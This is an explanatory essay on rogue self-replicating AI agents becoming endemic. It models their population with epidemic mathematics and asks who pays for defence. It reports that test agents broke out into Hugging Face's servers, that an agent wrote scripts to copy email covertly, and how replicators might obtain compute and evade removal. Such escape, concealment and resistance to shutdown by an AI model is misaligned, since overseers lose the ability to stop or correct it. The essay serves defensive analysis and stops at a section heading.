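# Endemic rogue AI agents as a permanent defensive burden

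## What it would mean for rogue AI agents to become endemic

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools and is no longer under any person's or organisation's control. If such agents could also copy themselves between machines, defenders might never remove the last of them. Rogue agents would then be endemic, meaning always present on the internet at a roughly steady level. Spam and ransomware already persist in this way, and the public pays continually to limit them. Nobody had reported a self-sustaining population of rogue agents by early December 2026, so this scenario remains hypothetical. The practical questions are how much effort it would take to keep the agents few, who would pay for it, and whether the cost would rise as the agents became more capable.

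### Agents, and what makes one rogue

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model joined to software that acts on the text. The software gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, the model writes a command (such as one to open a web page or run a program), the software executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, general-purpose systems took about five years to go from generating text to completing tasks that would take a person hours, days or even weeks. Owners pay for agents that can work unsupervised for long periods, and the same ability would let an agent without an owner keep running unnoticed.

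For the purposes of defence, an AI agent is rogue only when it no longer has an owner who can stop it and who answers for the damage it does. Newspapers often use the word more broadly, for agents that do things nobody intended. Schneier and Raghavan, in Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), compare such agents to the genies of folklore, which grant wishes literally. An agent asked to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan, but it isn't rogue in the narrower sense, because its owner can still stop it and answers for the damage. A United Nations scientific panel drew a similar line in September 2026. Its threshold for "loss of control", as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes it, is that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop the system.

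The link can break by accident, when a developer loses track of an agent during training or testing, or when an agent in commercial use escapes the environment its owner set up. An owner may also stop paying attention while a stored credit card keeps covering the bills. Some people may break the link on purpose. Dean Ball reports in Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* that he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sustaining agents as performance art or out of conviction. The arrival of new rogue agents from outside the existing population is called reseeding. It matters a good deal for cost because even a perfect clean-up lasts only until the next arrival.

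### Replication, and the two kinds of replicator

A replicating agent is one that can set up working copies of itself on other machines or accounts. It first obtains somewhere to run by renting a server, signing up for a free hosting plan, using stolen credentials or breaking into a device. It then transfers its files, starts the program and secures whatever the copy needs to keep running. The copy can then do the same. The replication rate is the number of new copies each copy makes per day, and the removal rate is the share of existing copies that defenders shut down per day.

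Running a copy of a large language model is expensive because it needs a lot of computing power, whereas most software costs almost nothing to run once written. Ball regards this as the only limit on the models' replication that comes from the technology itself. A copy must therefore either earn money to buy computing power or steal it. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, following a March 2026 paper by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, defines a self-sovereign agent as one that earns revenue, holds the money in a digital wallet whose keys it possesses, buys its own computing power, and replicates. An agent running on hijacked devices could replicate without doing the rest, since the devices' owners would be paying for the electricity.

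The contents of a copy depend on where the agent's model runs. An *API-based replicator* copies only its instructions and memory, and relies on a commercial provider to run the model. It sends requests to the model on the provider's computers through an API, or application programming interface. These copies can be small. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became very popular in early 2026, about 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one agent from another, and anyone can download the remaining software. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second would send those files in a small fraction of a second.

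A *weight-based replicator* carries or downloads its own model and runs it on the machines it occupies. It is named after the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up a terabyte, which the same home connection would need more than nine days to upload. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes and would need about thirteen hours.

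The two pose very different problems for a defender. An API-based replicator relies on a model provider for every step, so a provider that recognises the agent can stop it by closing its account, even though its files remain in place. Only a few companies sell models good enough for long, complicated tasks, so a few decisions by those companies could disable a whole population of these agents.

Recognizing a rogue agent is the hard part, because model providers together process tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) every day, and an agent that opens accounts and rents servers looks much like ordinary automation software. The agent could also get its model from somebody other than a vigilant provider, as criminals have already done. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes criminals who ran an attack agent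 on models that strangers had left open to the internet. The strangers paid for the computing, and the criminals avoided the bans that a provider would have imposed.

Defenders can't stop a weight-based replicator by closing an account. It can use an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published and can't recall, so anyone can run it. Defenders would have to find the occupied machines and clean them one at a time, across many owners and countries. If the machines formed a botnet, a network of hijacked devices used together, most owners would not know that anything was wrong.

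An agent that runs its own model needs suitable hardware. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun called this sort of escape "completely unrealistic" for now, because the most capable models need massive data centres and few places in the world could host them. A replicator on ordinary machines would have to use a smaller, weaker model. Early replicators that rely on a provider's API would therefore probably be more capable than self-hosted ones, but easier to switch off. That advantage for defenders shrinks as open-weight models improve, because an agent cut off by its provider could switch to a model it runs itself.

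### How far events had gone by December 2026

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four things that public discussion tends to conflate. In a break-in, an AI system gains unauthorised access to somebody's computers. In a break-out, it leaves the closed environment its developer meant to keep it in. Both had happened by the time Sourbut wrote in October, most prominently when OpenAI's test agents got out of their testing environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a full escape, an agent gets away from its developer entirely. In insider infiltration, the threat is inside an organisation. These last two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

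An endemic population could start only from full escape combined with replication. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout, so, as Ball notes, someone could have unplugged the machines as a last resort.

News from the following weeks did not change Sourbut's division. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written but never run scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, Hindustan Times reported. Despite rumours that AI had caused that month's failures at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and the bank JPMorgan Chase, investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

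### Eradication, suppression and uncontrolled growth

If replicating agents did get loose, defenders could aim at eradication, which means removing every copy so that defence can stop. After health workers eradicated smallpox, for example, countries stopped routine vaccination and saved the money. Suppression is a less ambitious goal that keeps the population low but leaves some copies in existence, so the effort never ends. If new copies outpace removals for long enough, the population grows out of control.

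Growth of that kind would still stop somewhere because computing power is finite, but the population could be large when it levels off. Ball can imagine one future in which agents gain so little from operating on their own that few self-sustaining ones exist, and another in which they multiply on an enormous scale. Agents could be endemic in either future, but the word "suppression" applies only if defenders are keeping their number down.

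Spam and ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) are the usual examples of suppression because nobody working against them expects to eliminate them. An attack costs little to launch, the tools survive any single police operation, and new offenders replace those who go to prison. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a widespread family of malicious software, and made arrests. Within a year Emotet was spreading again. Yet people still use email and firms still trade. Sourbut puts the damage from today's cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year and still judges it "largely manageable".

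Rogue agents would be harder to deter than ransomware gangs in one respect. Police can arrest the people behind ransomware, and those people may give up when profits fall, but a self-funding agent leaves no operator to punish, according to ITWeb. Rogue agents would also differ from spam, which costs almost nothing to send, because every copy of an agent needs computing power that somebody must supply. Defenders could therefore work against rogue agents by making that power harder to get, an option they never had against spam.

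### The four parts of the defensive burden

The defensive burden is the total recurring cost of living with such a population. Each of its four parts already has a counterpart in everyday life.

- **Prevention** stops agents from gaining a foothold. A dental practice pays a technician to install security updates every month.
- **Detection and removal** deals with those that get in. An internet provider employs staff to find customers' infected devices and disconnect them.
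- **Remaining losses** are the harm that defence fails to stop. A shop loses a week's takings after ransomware locks its till.
- **Inconvenience to legitimate users** is the cost that defence itself imposes. A customer has to solve a picture puzzle to prove that she is human before she can buy a train ticket.

Security budgets cover the first two parts and usually miss the others, so they understate the total. Reducing one part can also increase another. For example, a hosting company that required identity documents from every new customer would host fewer rogue agents but also turn away some honest customers.

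Much of the difficulty is that different people bear each part of the burden. The owner of an insecure camera saves money by ignoring updates, while the damage falls on the victims of attacks launched from the hijacked camera. Economists call this an externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on someone else. Some of those who leave security holes open have little choice. Gulf News reported that small companies, schools, hospitals and water plants can need years to patch their software and build defences.

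The size of the burden depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at the Georgia Institute of Technology, predicts that self-replicating models will do little that is new and will mainly "change the economics between attackers and defenders", because AI would take over work that people must now do by hand to adapt malicious software to each type of device.

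### The dispute over whether to prepare

Ball considers self-sustaining agents inevitable and compares their arrival to that of a new species in an ecosystem. He thinks no regulation will prevent it, not even a ban on open-weight models, so people should work out which agents to fight and which to live alongside. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a study of self-replication in October 2026 and also expects "a future awash with agents running on all types of hardware", some of them outside human control, quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026).

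Many critics object to the word "rogue". Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told reporters that the agents in the summer's incidents did exactly what their training had taught them, inside test environments with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne described the Hugging Face break-in as negligence. A sceptic quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agents in an Anthropic incident were only following human instructions. A related complaint is that much of what is called rogue AI is ordinary crime with better tools, and the attack agent that Help Net Security described fits that complaint.

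These critics have a strong case about the incidents so far, and it affects who should pay for defence. If careless engineering lets agents out, the cheapest defence is better engineering, and developers are the obvious people to fund it. If criminals are behind the agents, policing still works. But neither point settles whether anyone could remove a replicating agent once it was loose. A weight-based replicator faithfully following careless instructions, or a criminal's, would be just as hard to find and delete as one with its own aims.

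Thickstun's objection about hardware is more fundamental, because if it holds, no lasting population can form outside the data centres. It is also the objection that new evidence can most easily overturn. He said in September that the fears would seem more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. The next month, Anthropic's study reported that a small open-weight model had done so on a simplified test network. The objection now depends on how capable a model can be while still fitting on the machines a replicator could realistically seize.

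## Mathematical models of a population that is held down but not removed

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind ITWeb's definition, gave the basic condition for replicating agents to persist. A lineage, meaning one agent and all the copies descended from it, persists when new copies appear faster than defenders take existing ones down. In symbols, the condition is b > g, where b is the replication rate and g is the removal rate, both per day.

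Money limits b for an agent that buys its own servers. Qu and colleagues required its expected revenue to cover the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They doubted that agents could earn that much yet, citing the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on freelance projects in which leading agents succeeded only 2.5% of the time. But they noted that models were improving rapidly and getting cheaper to run, and that no comprehensive benchmark measured both what an agent earns and what it spends.

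### The standard epidemic model, and its use for computer viruses

Comparing b with g gives only the direction of change. The natural starting point for estimating the number of agents is the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), in which a clean machine can become infected, recover, and immediately be at risk again. Feller formulated the model in the 1930s and Weiss and Dishon popularised it in the 1970s, according to *Cutoff for the logistic SIS epidemic model with self-infection* (He, Luczak and Ross, 2024).

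Let x be the share of machines that the agents occupy. Each copy would make b new ones a day if every machine it reached were free, but a share x already hosts a copy, so it makes only b(1 − x). Defenders meanwhile clear a share g. The daily change in x is therefore

bx(1 − x) − gx

and this is zero when x = 1 − g/b. If copying runs twice as fast as removal, the agents end up on half of the machines. If b is below g, they die out.

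*AgentWorm* (2026) applies the model to malicious instructions that pass from one agent to another, which is a different problem from agents copying themselves. It projects that about 95% of 40,000 running copies of OpenClaw, each in contact with five others per cycle, would stay compromised under sporadic monitoring. The rate at which agents accept the instructions comes from tests on several models, but the recovery rate of 0.05 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

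Chance can end a lineage while it is small, but is unlikely to end an established one. He and colleagues report that the average time for an established infection to die out by chance grows exponentially with the number of machines. For 1,000 machines, with the spread rate b twice the removal rate g, their formula gives at least 10^80 days. When g is above b, clearing the infection takes roughly ln(N)/(g − b) days, where N is the number of machines. A network of a million machines, most of them infected, would be clean in about 140 days if the removal rate exceeded the spread rate by 0.1 a day.

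Kephart and White, at IBM, applied the SIS model to computer viruses in 1991. Ordinary epidemic models let every individual infect every other, but computer users at the time swapped disks within small groups, and dealers passed software to customers but rarely received any back. Kephart and White therefore modelled the machines as a network, with arrows showing which way programs flowed, as Serazzi and Zanero recount in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*. With fewer links, infections spread more slowly and were less likely to start an epidemic. An infection persisted only above a threshold that depended on the contact and cure rates, a result that *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies to worms that infect AI agents. Kephart and White's follow-up, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), found that only a small fraction of known viruses had turned up in real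 incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. Kephart and White also proposed checking the neighbours of any machine found to be infected, a defence that took little effort.

The viruses that survived settled at very low levels. In the simple SIS model that happens only if g is slightly below b, and it was hard to believe that every surviving virus met this condition by chance. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) examined reports of 814 viruses between February 1996 and March 2000. Many strains disappeared within two months. The rest had typical lifetimes of about 14 months for viruses in boot sectors and document macros, and six to nine months for those in program files, even though anti-virus software usually reached the market within days or weeks of the first report.

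Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's explanation was that the internet is a scale-free network, in which a few machines have vastly more links than the average. Those hubs catch the infection again soon after each cleaning and pass it on. They found no threshold on such a network, so the infection persists at a very low level even when it spreads slowly. Suppose that machines have six links on average and that cleaning is about fifteen times as fast as infection along any one link. Their approximation then gives an infected share of 1.2%, whereas the infection would die out if every machine had exactly six links. Halving the infection rate would cut the share to about 0.007%.

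Later work qualified this. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* recovers a threshold by adding the tight clusters that real networks contain, and *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with showing that any finite scale-free network has one. The dispute probably matters less for replicating agents than it did for email viruses. An agent that rents servers or scans for vulnerable devices doesn't need an address book to spread, so a model without a contact network describes it better.

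### Why some agents remain when removal is faster than copying

Suppose that defenders are ahead, with g above b. If no new agents arrived, the population would shrink exponentially until none were left. Now let s be the number of new rogue agents that reseeding brings in each day. While agents are few compared with the machines available, crowding has no effect, and a population of N agents changes by s + bN − gN a day. It stops changing at

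N = s / (g − b)

which is above zero for as long as reseeding continues.

Han, Molchanov and Whitmeyer (2018), in *Population Processes with Immigration*, analyzed a version of this model that includes chance. The average settles at the same level, and the variance is gs/(g − b)². With s at ten arrivals a day, b at 0.139 and g at 0.239, there would be 100 live agents on average, with a standard deviation of about 15.

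Following each arrival separately gives the same figure. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) models how unsafe behaviour passes between communicating agents. In the simplest case, one affected agent leads to an outbreak of 1/(1 − R) agents on average, including itself, where R is the average number of agents that each one affects before it recovers or somebody isolates it. For replicating agents, R is b/g, or 0.58 with these numbers. Each arrival therefore accounts for about 2.4 agents, including itself, and each of these survives for about 4.2 days, so ten arrivals a day keep 100 agents alive. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the contact or recovery rates in their model, so it supports the arithmetic but not any particular value of R.

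Accidental reseeding is hard to stop because a large population of agents makes so many decisions that failures can be common even if each decision is very unlikely to go wrong. If one decision in a billion failed, agents making ten billion decisions a day would still produce about ten failures a day. Deliberate releases would add to these.

Malaria is an example of a population that can be sustained by arrivals. *A sticky situation* reports 249,250 imported cases and 4,993 locally acquired ones across 30 countries at or near elimination. Each imported case led to only about 0.04 local ones, so local transmission alone could not have sustained the disease. *How absolute is zero?* (Cohen, Moonen and colleagues, 2010) proposes the term "controlled non-endemic malaria" for places where imports still cause a substantial number of local cases. By this stricter usage, rogue agents held at s/(g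 − b) would not be endemic either. Defenders would still have to keep removing them, but the distinction points to a remedy, because halving the arrivals would halve the population without any change in removal.

### The cheapest level of suppression

Faster removal costs more, and so does leaving agents alive, so there is a removal rate at which the total is lowest. Suppose that removing agents at rate g costs c × g a day and that each live agent does h of harm a day. The daily burden is then

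cg + hs / (g − b)

Raising g by a small amount adds c times that amount to the cost of removal and saves hs/(g − b)² times that amount in harm. The total is lowest where the added cost equals the saving, so the best removal rate is

g = b + √(hs/c)

At that rate the number of live agents is √(cs/h), and the daily burden is

cb + 2√(chs)

Defenders would spend cb just to keep pace with copying. The rest of the cost comes from reseeding, and it splits evenly between extra removal and the harm that surviving agents do. The model has no separate terms for the other parts of the defensive burden, which are prevention and inconvenience to legitimate users. These could change b, s or c, and a full accounting would have to add their costs.

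In an invented example, the population doubles every five days when nobody removes any agents, which makes b about 0.139. Five days is just a round number, because experimenters have measured doubling times only on test networks. Ten new agents arrive each day, c is $10 million, and each live agent does $10,000 of harm a day. The best removal rate is then 0.239. Defenders would spend $2.39 million a day on removal and suffer $1 million in harm from 100 live agents, for a total of $3.39 million a day, or about $1.2 billion a year. The table gives the new optimum when only one figure changes.

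| Change to the invented example | Best removal rate per day | Live agents | Daily burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 100 | $3.39 million |
| Replication rate doubles | 0.377 | 100 | $4.77 million |
| Reseeding quadruples | 0.339 | 200 | $5.39 million |
| Removal cost doubles | 0.209 | 141 | $5.60 million |
| Harm per agent rises tenfold | 0.455 | 32 | $7.71 million |

Doubling the replication rate raises the burden by 41% but does not change the number of agents. A published count of live agents could therefore stay flat for years while the burden of keeping it flat grew.

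The table also assumes that defenders respond at once. If they held g at 0.239 while b rose to 0.229 (a doubling time of three days), the population would climb to 1,000 and the daily burden would be about $12.4 million, against $4.3 million if they had sped up removal. The population would take about 70 days to get halfway there, so the defenders might not realise at first how far behind they had fallen. Once b passes g, there is no steady level below saturation, and the population grows exponentially until it runs short of machines or money to rent them.

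### How far the assumptions hold

The cost of removal probably rises faster than linearly. *Towards the endgame and beyond* describes how the remaining infected people become harder and more expensive to find as a disease grows rare. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* puts the last stage of polio eradication at about $0.5 billion a year, or $18 million per case averted, when only 27 wild cases had appeared that year. Suppose the cost of removal in the invented example rose with the square of g but was still $2.39 million when g was 0.239. Doubling the replication rate would then roughly double the lowest possible burden, from about $3.2 million to $6.4 million a day.

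But the formula could also overstate the burden. It assumes that faster removal takes more effort regardless of how many agents there are, as if defenders had to search the whole internet every day. If the burden depended only on the number of agents removed, faster removal would always reduce it, because each early removal prevents later copies. As removal got faster, the burden would fall towards that of removing only the new arrivals, and the replication rate would hardly matter. A model provider with a reliable way to recognise API-based replicators would be close to that position. Anyone hunting weight-based replicators through millions of home and office machines would be closer to the original formula. Much of the disagreement about whether the burden would grow is about which of these assumptions is more accurate.

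Removal can also only go so fast, whatever the budget. A removal rate of 0.377 per day means the average copy survives for 2.7 days. In that time somebody has to notice it, find out who owns the machine and get the owner or the hosting company to act. Ordinary worms have left far less time. Serazzi and Zanero report that Slammer, in January 2003, doubled about every 8.5 seconds and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A weight-based replicator would spread much more slowly because each copy needs gigabytes of model data.

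A limit on the number of removals per day would be more dangerous than a limit on speed, because it creates a tipping point. Suppose the defenders in the example could remove at most 50 agents a day, though they would normally need to remove only 24. If a sudden release pushed the population above about 290, new copies and arrivals would outnumber removals, and the population would keep growing. Below that level, it would fall back to 100. Malaria researchers have debated a similar possibility. Griffin (2016), in *Is a reproduction number of one a threshold for Plasmodium falciparum malaria*, notes that simple models allow malaria to persist even after control measures bring transmission below the usual threshold. Two detailed models fitted to data showed no such effect, because people with immunity pass on less infection. Security updates might similarly reduce spread between computers,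 but only if defenders install them when they clean a machine.

Code Red, a 2001 worm, existed only in a computer's memory, so a restart removed it, but the same machine could catch it again minutes later. Installing a security update made the machine immune. Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in its July outbreak and 275,000 at its peak when it reactivated on 1 August, and Serazzi and Zanero think that patching in between probably explains the drop. They add that a model with permanent recovery often fits such cases better than SIS. If defenders clean machines without updating them, their true removal rate is lower than the rate they record. In the invented example, if agents immediately reoccupied two in every five cleaned machines, the population would settle above 2,000, and a slightly higher share would let it grow without limit.

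Updates may not help in every case. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that worms that hijack AI agents exploit the agents' willingness to follow instructions. That willingness is what makes the agents useful, so no update can remove the weakness. An agent that rents servers with its own money doesn't need to exploit a weakness in them.

Assumptions about adaptation are the hardest to test, because adaptation changes b and g themselves. The most advanced agents that Qu and colleagues describe would monitor which copies get banned, try out changes to their own code and keep the ones that work. Even agents that never rewrote themselves could become harder to remove if some copies hid better than others, since defenders would catch the conspicuous ones while the others multiplied. The same spending would then produce a lower g each year. But Qu and colleagues acknowledge that agents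 which modify themselves often break things that used to work, and defenders adapt too. A steady level calculated from today's rates would therefore hold only until one side improved.

### Eradication as an investment

*Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) treats eradication as an investment because it lets spending stop. International donors spent about $100 million over ten years to eradicate smallpox, beyond what control already cost, and the world has since saved about $1.35 billion a year in vaccinations and illness. At a 3% discount rate, Barrett puts the benefits at about 450 times the cost. He concludes that where eradication is possible, governments should choose either a fairly low level of control or eradication. A very high level of control never makes sense, because slightly more effort would let them stop paying. *Optimal disease eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007)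 derives the same result from a dynamic model of vaccination.

In the invented example, the equivalent of Barrett's dividend is cb, or $1.39 million a day. As reseeding becomes rarer, the burden falls towards that figure, but it can't go lower while defenders keep up the same watch. They would save the remaining $1.39 million a day only if they removed the last copy and then ended the watch.

Reseeding from open-weight models prevents defenders from standing down. With ten arrivals a day, the next agent would appear, on average, 2.4 hours after defenders had removed the last. Even one arrival a year would require a permanent watch, since an unopposed population that doubled every five days would pass a million in about 100 days. Malaria programmes had the same problem. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* cites a 1961 expert committee's finding that the consolidation phase,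 which follows the main attack on the disease, still cost 65–75% as much per year as the attack.

If defenders can never stop suppressing the population, they have no reason to go beyond the level that minimizes the combined cost of suppression and harm. Raising the removal rate in the example from 0.239 to 0.339 would halve the population to 50, but it would cost an extra $1 million a day to prevent $500,000 of harm.

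Barrett's argument for eradication is strongest at the start of an outbreak. A new disease has infected few people, so clearing it takes less effort than it would later, and he thought this favoured swift action against SARS in 2003. The first API-based replicators might offer a similar chance if they all depended on a few closed models whose providers could cut them off. But eradication has to succeed everywhere at once, so it depends on the place where it is hardest to achieve. For rogue agents, that could be a single provider or hosting company that declined to cooperate. The chance would also disappear once an open-weight model could do the same work.

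Countries also have less incentive to pay when eradication is no longer possible. The end of smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year, worth around $5 billion in present value, so it would have gained even if it had paid the whole $100 million itself. No single country gains that much from suppression. In Barrett's account, the usual result of disease control is that one country's efforts reduce the risk of imported infections elsewhere, so other countries do less.

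## Economic theory of who pays for shared defence

Firms and households have the same reason as countries to leave defence to others. Someone who removes a replicating agent from a machine pays the whole cost, but the removal also protects everyone the agent would have reached next. Economists call it free-riding when people rely on others' spending and cut their own. How much free-riding to expect depends on the type of defence.

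### An infected television box

Krebs on Security (2026) reported in January that a botnet called Kimwolf had taken over more than two million devices. About two-thirds were cheap Android television boxes, which sellers often advertise as a way to stream subscription channels for free. The botnet's operators used the infected devices to knock websites offline and sold access to the owners' internet connections.

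The box still plays films while it does this. Its owner pays for the extra bandwidth, as Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026) notes of a similar operation, but most people could not tell which device was using it. The serious harm falls on strangers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, some victims of Kimwolf and related botnets reported tens of thousands of dollars in losses and repair costs. Suppose an infected box costs its owner $5 a year and strangers $100. Replacing it for $40 would save the owner and strangers a combined $105 in the first year, but leave the owner $35 worse off over that year.

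Other parties can sometimes act far more cheaply than the owners. In November 2026 Google and its partners shut down a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). The manufacturer had installed the malicious software itself. If an owner deleted the software, it reinstalled itself at the next restart, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet*. Google took over the control servers' addresses through legal action, banned the manufacturer from making certified devices and closed the gap in its own tests. Such gains may not last, since Kimwolf grew from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days after an earlier takedown.

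### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compared three ways that separate contributions can combine into a benefit everyone shares. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied them to computer security.

In the weakest-link case, everyone is only as safe as the least careful member, like a city whose wall has one low section. Anyone who does less than the others reduces their own safety too, so Hirshleifer found relatively little underspending. Varian found none if all members have the same costs and benefits. If costs and benefits differ, the member with the least to gain for each dollar spent sets the level for everyone.

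Patching home devices fits this case within a single household. Krebs on Security describes how a guest's phone with hidden proxy software could let attackers onto a home network, where they would infect the photo frame and the television box. This case fits the internet as a whole less well, because the number of agents depends on how many devices are vulnerable, and a single vulnerable device makes little difference. Television-box owners also would gain almost nothing from patching, so the optimistic result for identical members does not apply to them.

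In the total-effort case, security depends on the sum of what everyone does. Monitoring networks is a good example, since each network that watches for suspicious traffic improves the chance that somebody will spot a new replicator early. Let v be the value of success to one network, c the cost of a unit of effort, and P(x) the chance of success when total effort is x. The network stops when

vP′(x) = c

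where P′(x) is the extra chance of success from one more unit. The group as a whole would gain from continuing until the combined value to all members, multiplied by P′(x), had fallen to c. In Varian's model, the network with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. Adding more identical networks leaves total effort unchanged even though more of them would benefit from an increase.

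In the best-shot case, only the largest single effort counts. Once one team has built a reliable tool for detecting rogue agents, a worse tool adds nothing, so everyone has a reason to wait for somebody else to build the reliable one. Hirshleifer found that underspending was worst in this case. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people and found, as predicted, the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

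But a best-shot problem needs only one willing contributor. Benjamin Brundage, a 22-year-old student and founder of a small security firm, worked out how the Kimwolf botnet was spreading while he studied for his final exams. His firm's research led dozens of proxy companies to fix their networks, which Krebs on Security reports helped break the botnet into much smaller pieces. Governments can also use limited money well here, because one grant could pay for a tool that everybody uses.

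### Two firms that each spend too little

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied cases in which one party's safety depends on its neighbours' precautions. Their main example was airlines that transfer baggage to one another, but their figures also apply to two firms with connected networks. An unprotected firm has a 10% chance each year of an infection that costs it $1,000. It also has a 20% chance of hosting an agent that does $1,000 of damage to the other firm, even if that firm is protected. Neither firm can lose the $1,000 more than once a year.

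Suppose protection costs $95. If firm B has protected itself, firm A gains by doing the same, because it avoids an expected loss of $100. If B has not, protection is worth only $80 to A, because A might suffer the loss anyway. Either both firms protect themselves or neither does, and a credible promise by one to protect itself is enough to persuade the other.

If protection costs $150, a promise is no longer enough, because each firm would save money by going unprotected whatever the other did. Each would then have an expected cost of $280, although both could have been safe for $150 each. The table shows how three rules would change firm A's expected cost.

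| Rule | Both protect | Only B protects | Only A protects | Neither protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $150 | $100 | $350 | $280 |
| Each firm pays for harm it causes the other | $150 | $300 | $150 | $280 |
| Taxpayers give each protected firm $75 | $75 | $100 | $275 | $280 |
| A $75 levy on each firm funds the same subsidy | $150 | $175 | $350 | $355 |

Under any of the three rules, A and B each do better by protecting themselves, whatever the other does. Protecting both firms costs $300 in every case. Taxpayers pay half of that under the subsidy, while the firms pay all of it under liability or the levy.

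Liability is the hardest of these to apply because somebody has to prove who caused the harm. Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which a party had to pay for damage to others because it had failed to invest in protection. The November botnet shows how many parties can be involved. Oxylabs, a proxy company whose software had reached the infected boxes, said it had no record of the manufacturer and that a developer had faked the owners' consent. Ordinary insurance does not solve the problem either, because an insurer pays for its own client's losses no matter who caused them.

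Kunreuther and Heal considered the problem worse for computer networks than for airlines, because one compromised machine can endanger all the others. With the figures above, protection is worth $100 to a firm with no unprotected neighbours, $80 with one and about $11 with ten. A firm that could buy it for $50 would do so only if three or fewer neighbours were unprotected. A temporary subsidy could therefore lead some firms to buy protection, making it worthwhile for others to buy it even after the subsidy ended.

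This assumes that protection fails against threats from a neighbour. If a security update blocks an agent wherever it comes from, the incentive is the opposite. As with vaccination, the more people protect themselves, the less reason the rest have to do so. A replicating agent could create both problems, because an update might close the hole it normally uses while a stolen password would still let it in through a trusted partner. Subsidies for updates might then have to be permanent.

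### How much one firm should spend

In 2002 Gordon and Loeb worked out how much a firm should spend to protect its own information. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains the reasoning. If a breach has probability v and would cost L, the expected loss is vL. Spending reduces the probability, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, so the firm should stop when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. For two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, the firm should never spend more than vL/e, about 37% of the expected loss.

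Suppose a firm expects to lose $1 million a year to breaches, and spending $100,000 on security would halve the loss, $200,000 would cut it to a third and $300,000 to a quarter. The firm would minimise its total cost by spending about $216,000. If the same breaches also did $3 million of expected harm to outsiders, spending about $532,000 would minimise the combined cost to the firm and outsiders. The firm has no financial reason to spend the extra $316,000. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes this kind of underinvestment as rational.

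The 37% limit does not hold for every curve that satisfies the original assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives one that makes it worthwhile to spend nearly 50% of the expected loss. With slightly looser assumptions, the share can approach 100%. Willemson also saw no reason to think that the original curves described any real system. Even where the limit holds, it applies to one firm's spending on one set of information, not to the total defensive burden.

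### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on the party that could avoid them most cheaply, which lawyers call the least-cost avoider. Varian shows that in the total-effort case, a fine equal to the harm done to everyone else would give that party the right incentive.

The principle works less well when several parties must take care. If victims receive full compensation, they have no financial reason to protect themselves, and in the weakest-link case their carelessness would undo everyone else's work. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. He also warns that generous payments would attract many claimants and might encourage some people to seek harm.

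The manufacturer of the infected television boxes could have avoided the harm at no cost by leaving out the malicious software. But it was the wrongdoer, and victims in other countries might struggle to collect damages from it. Google could probably have prevented the harm at the next lowest cost, because a single improvement to its tests covered every certified model. Relying on the boxes' owners would have been among the most expensive options, since each of them would have had to diagnose and replace a device.

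### Moving attackers elsewhere or reducing their number

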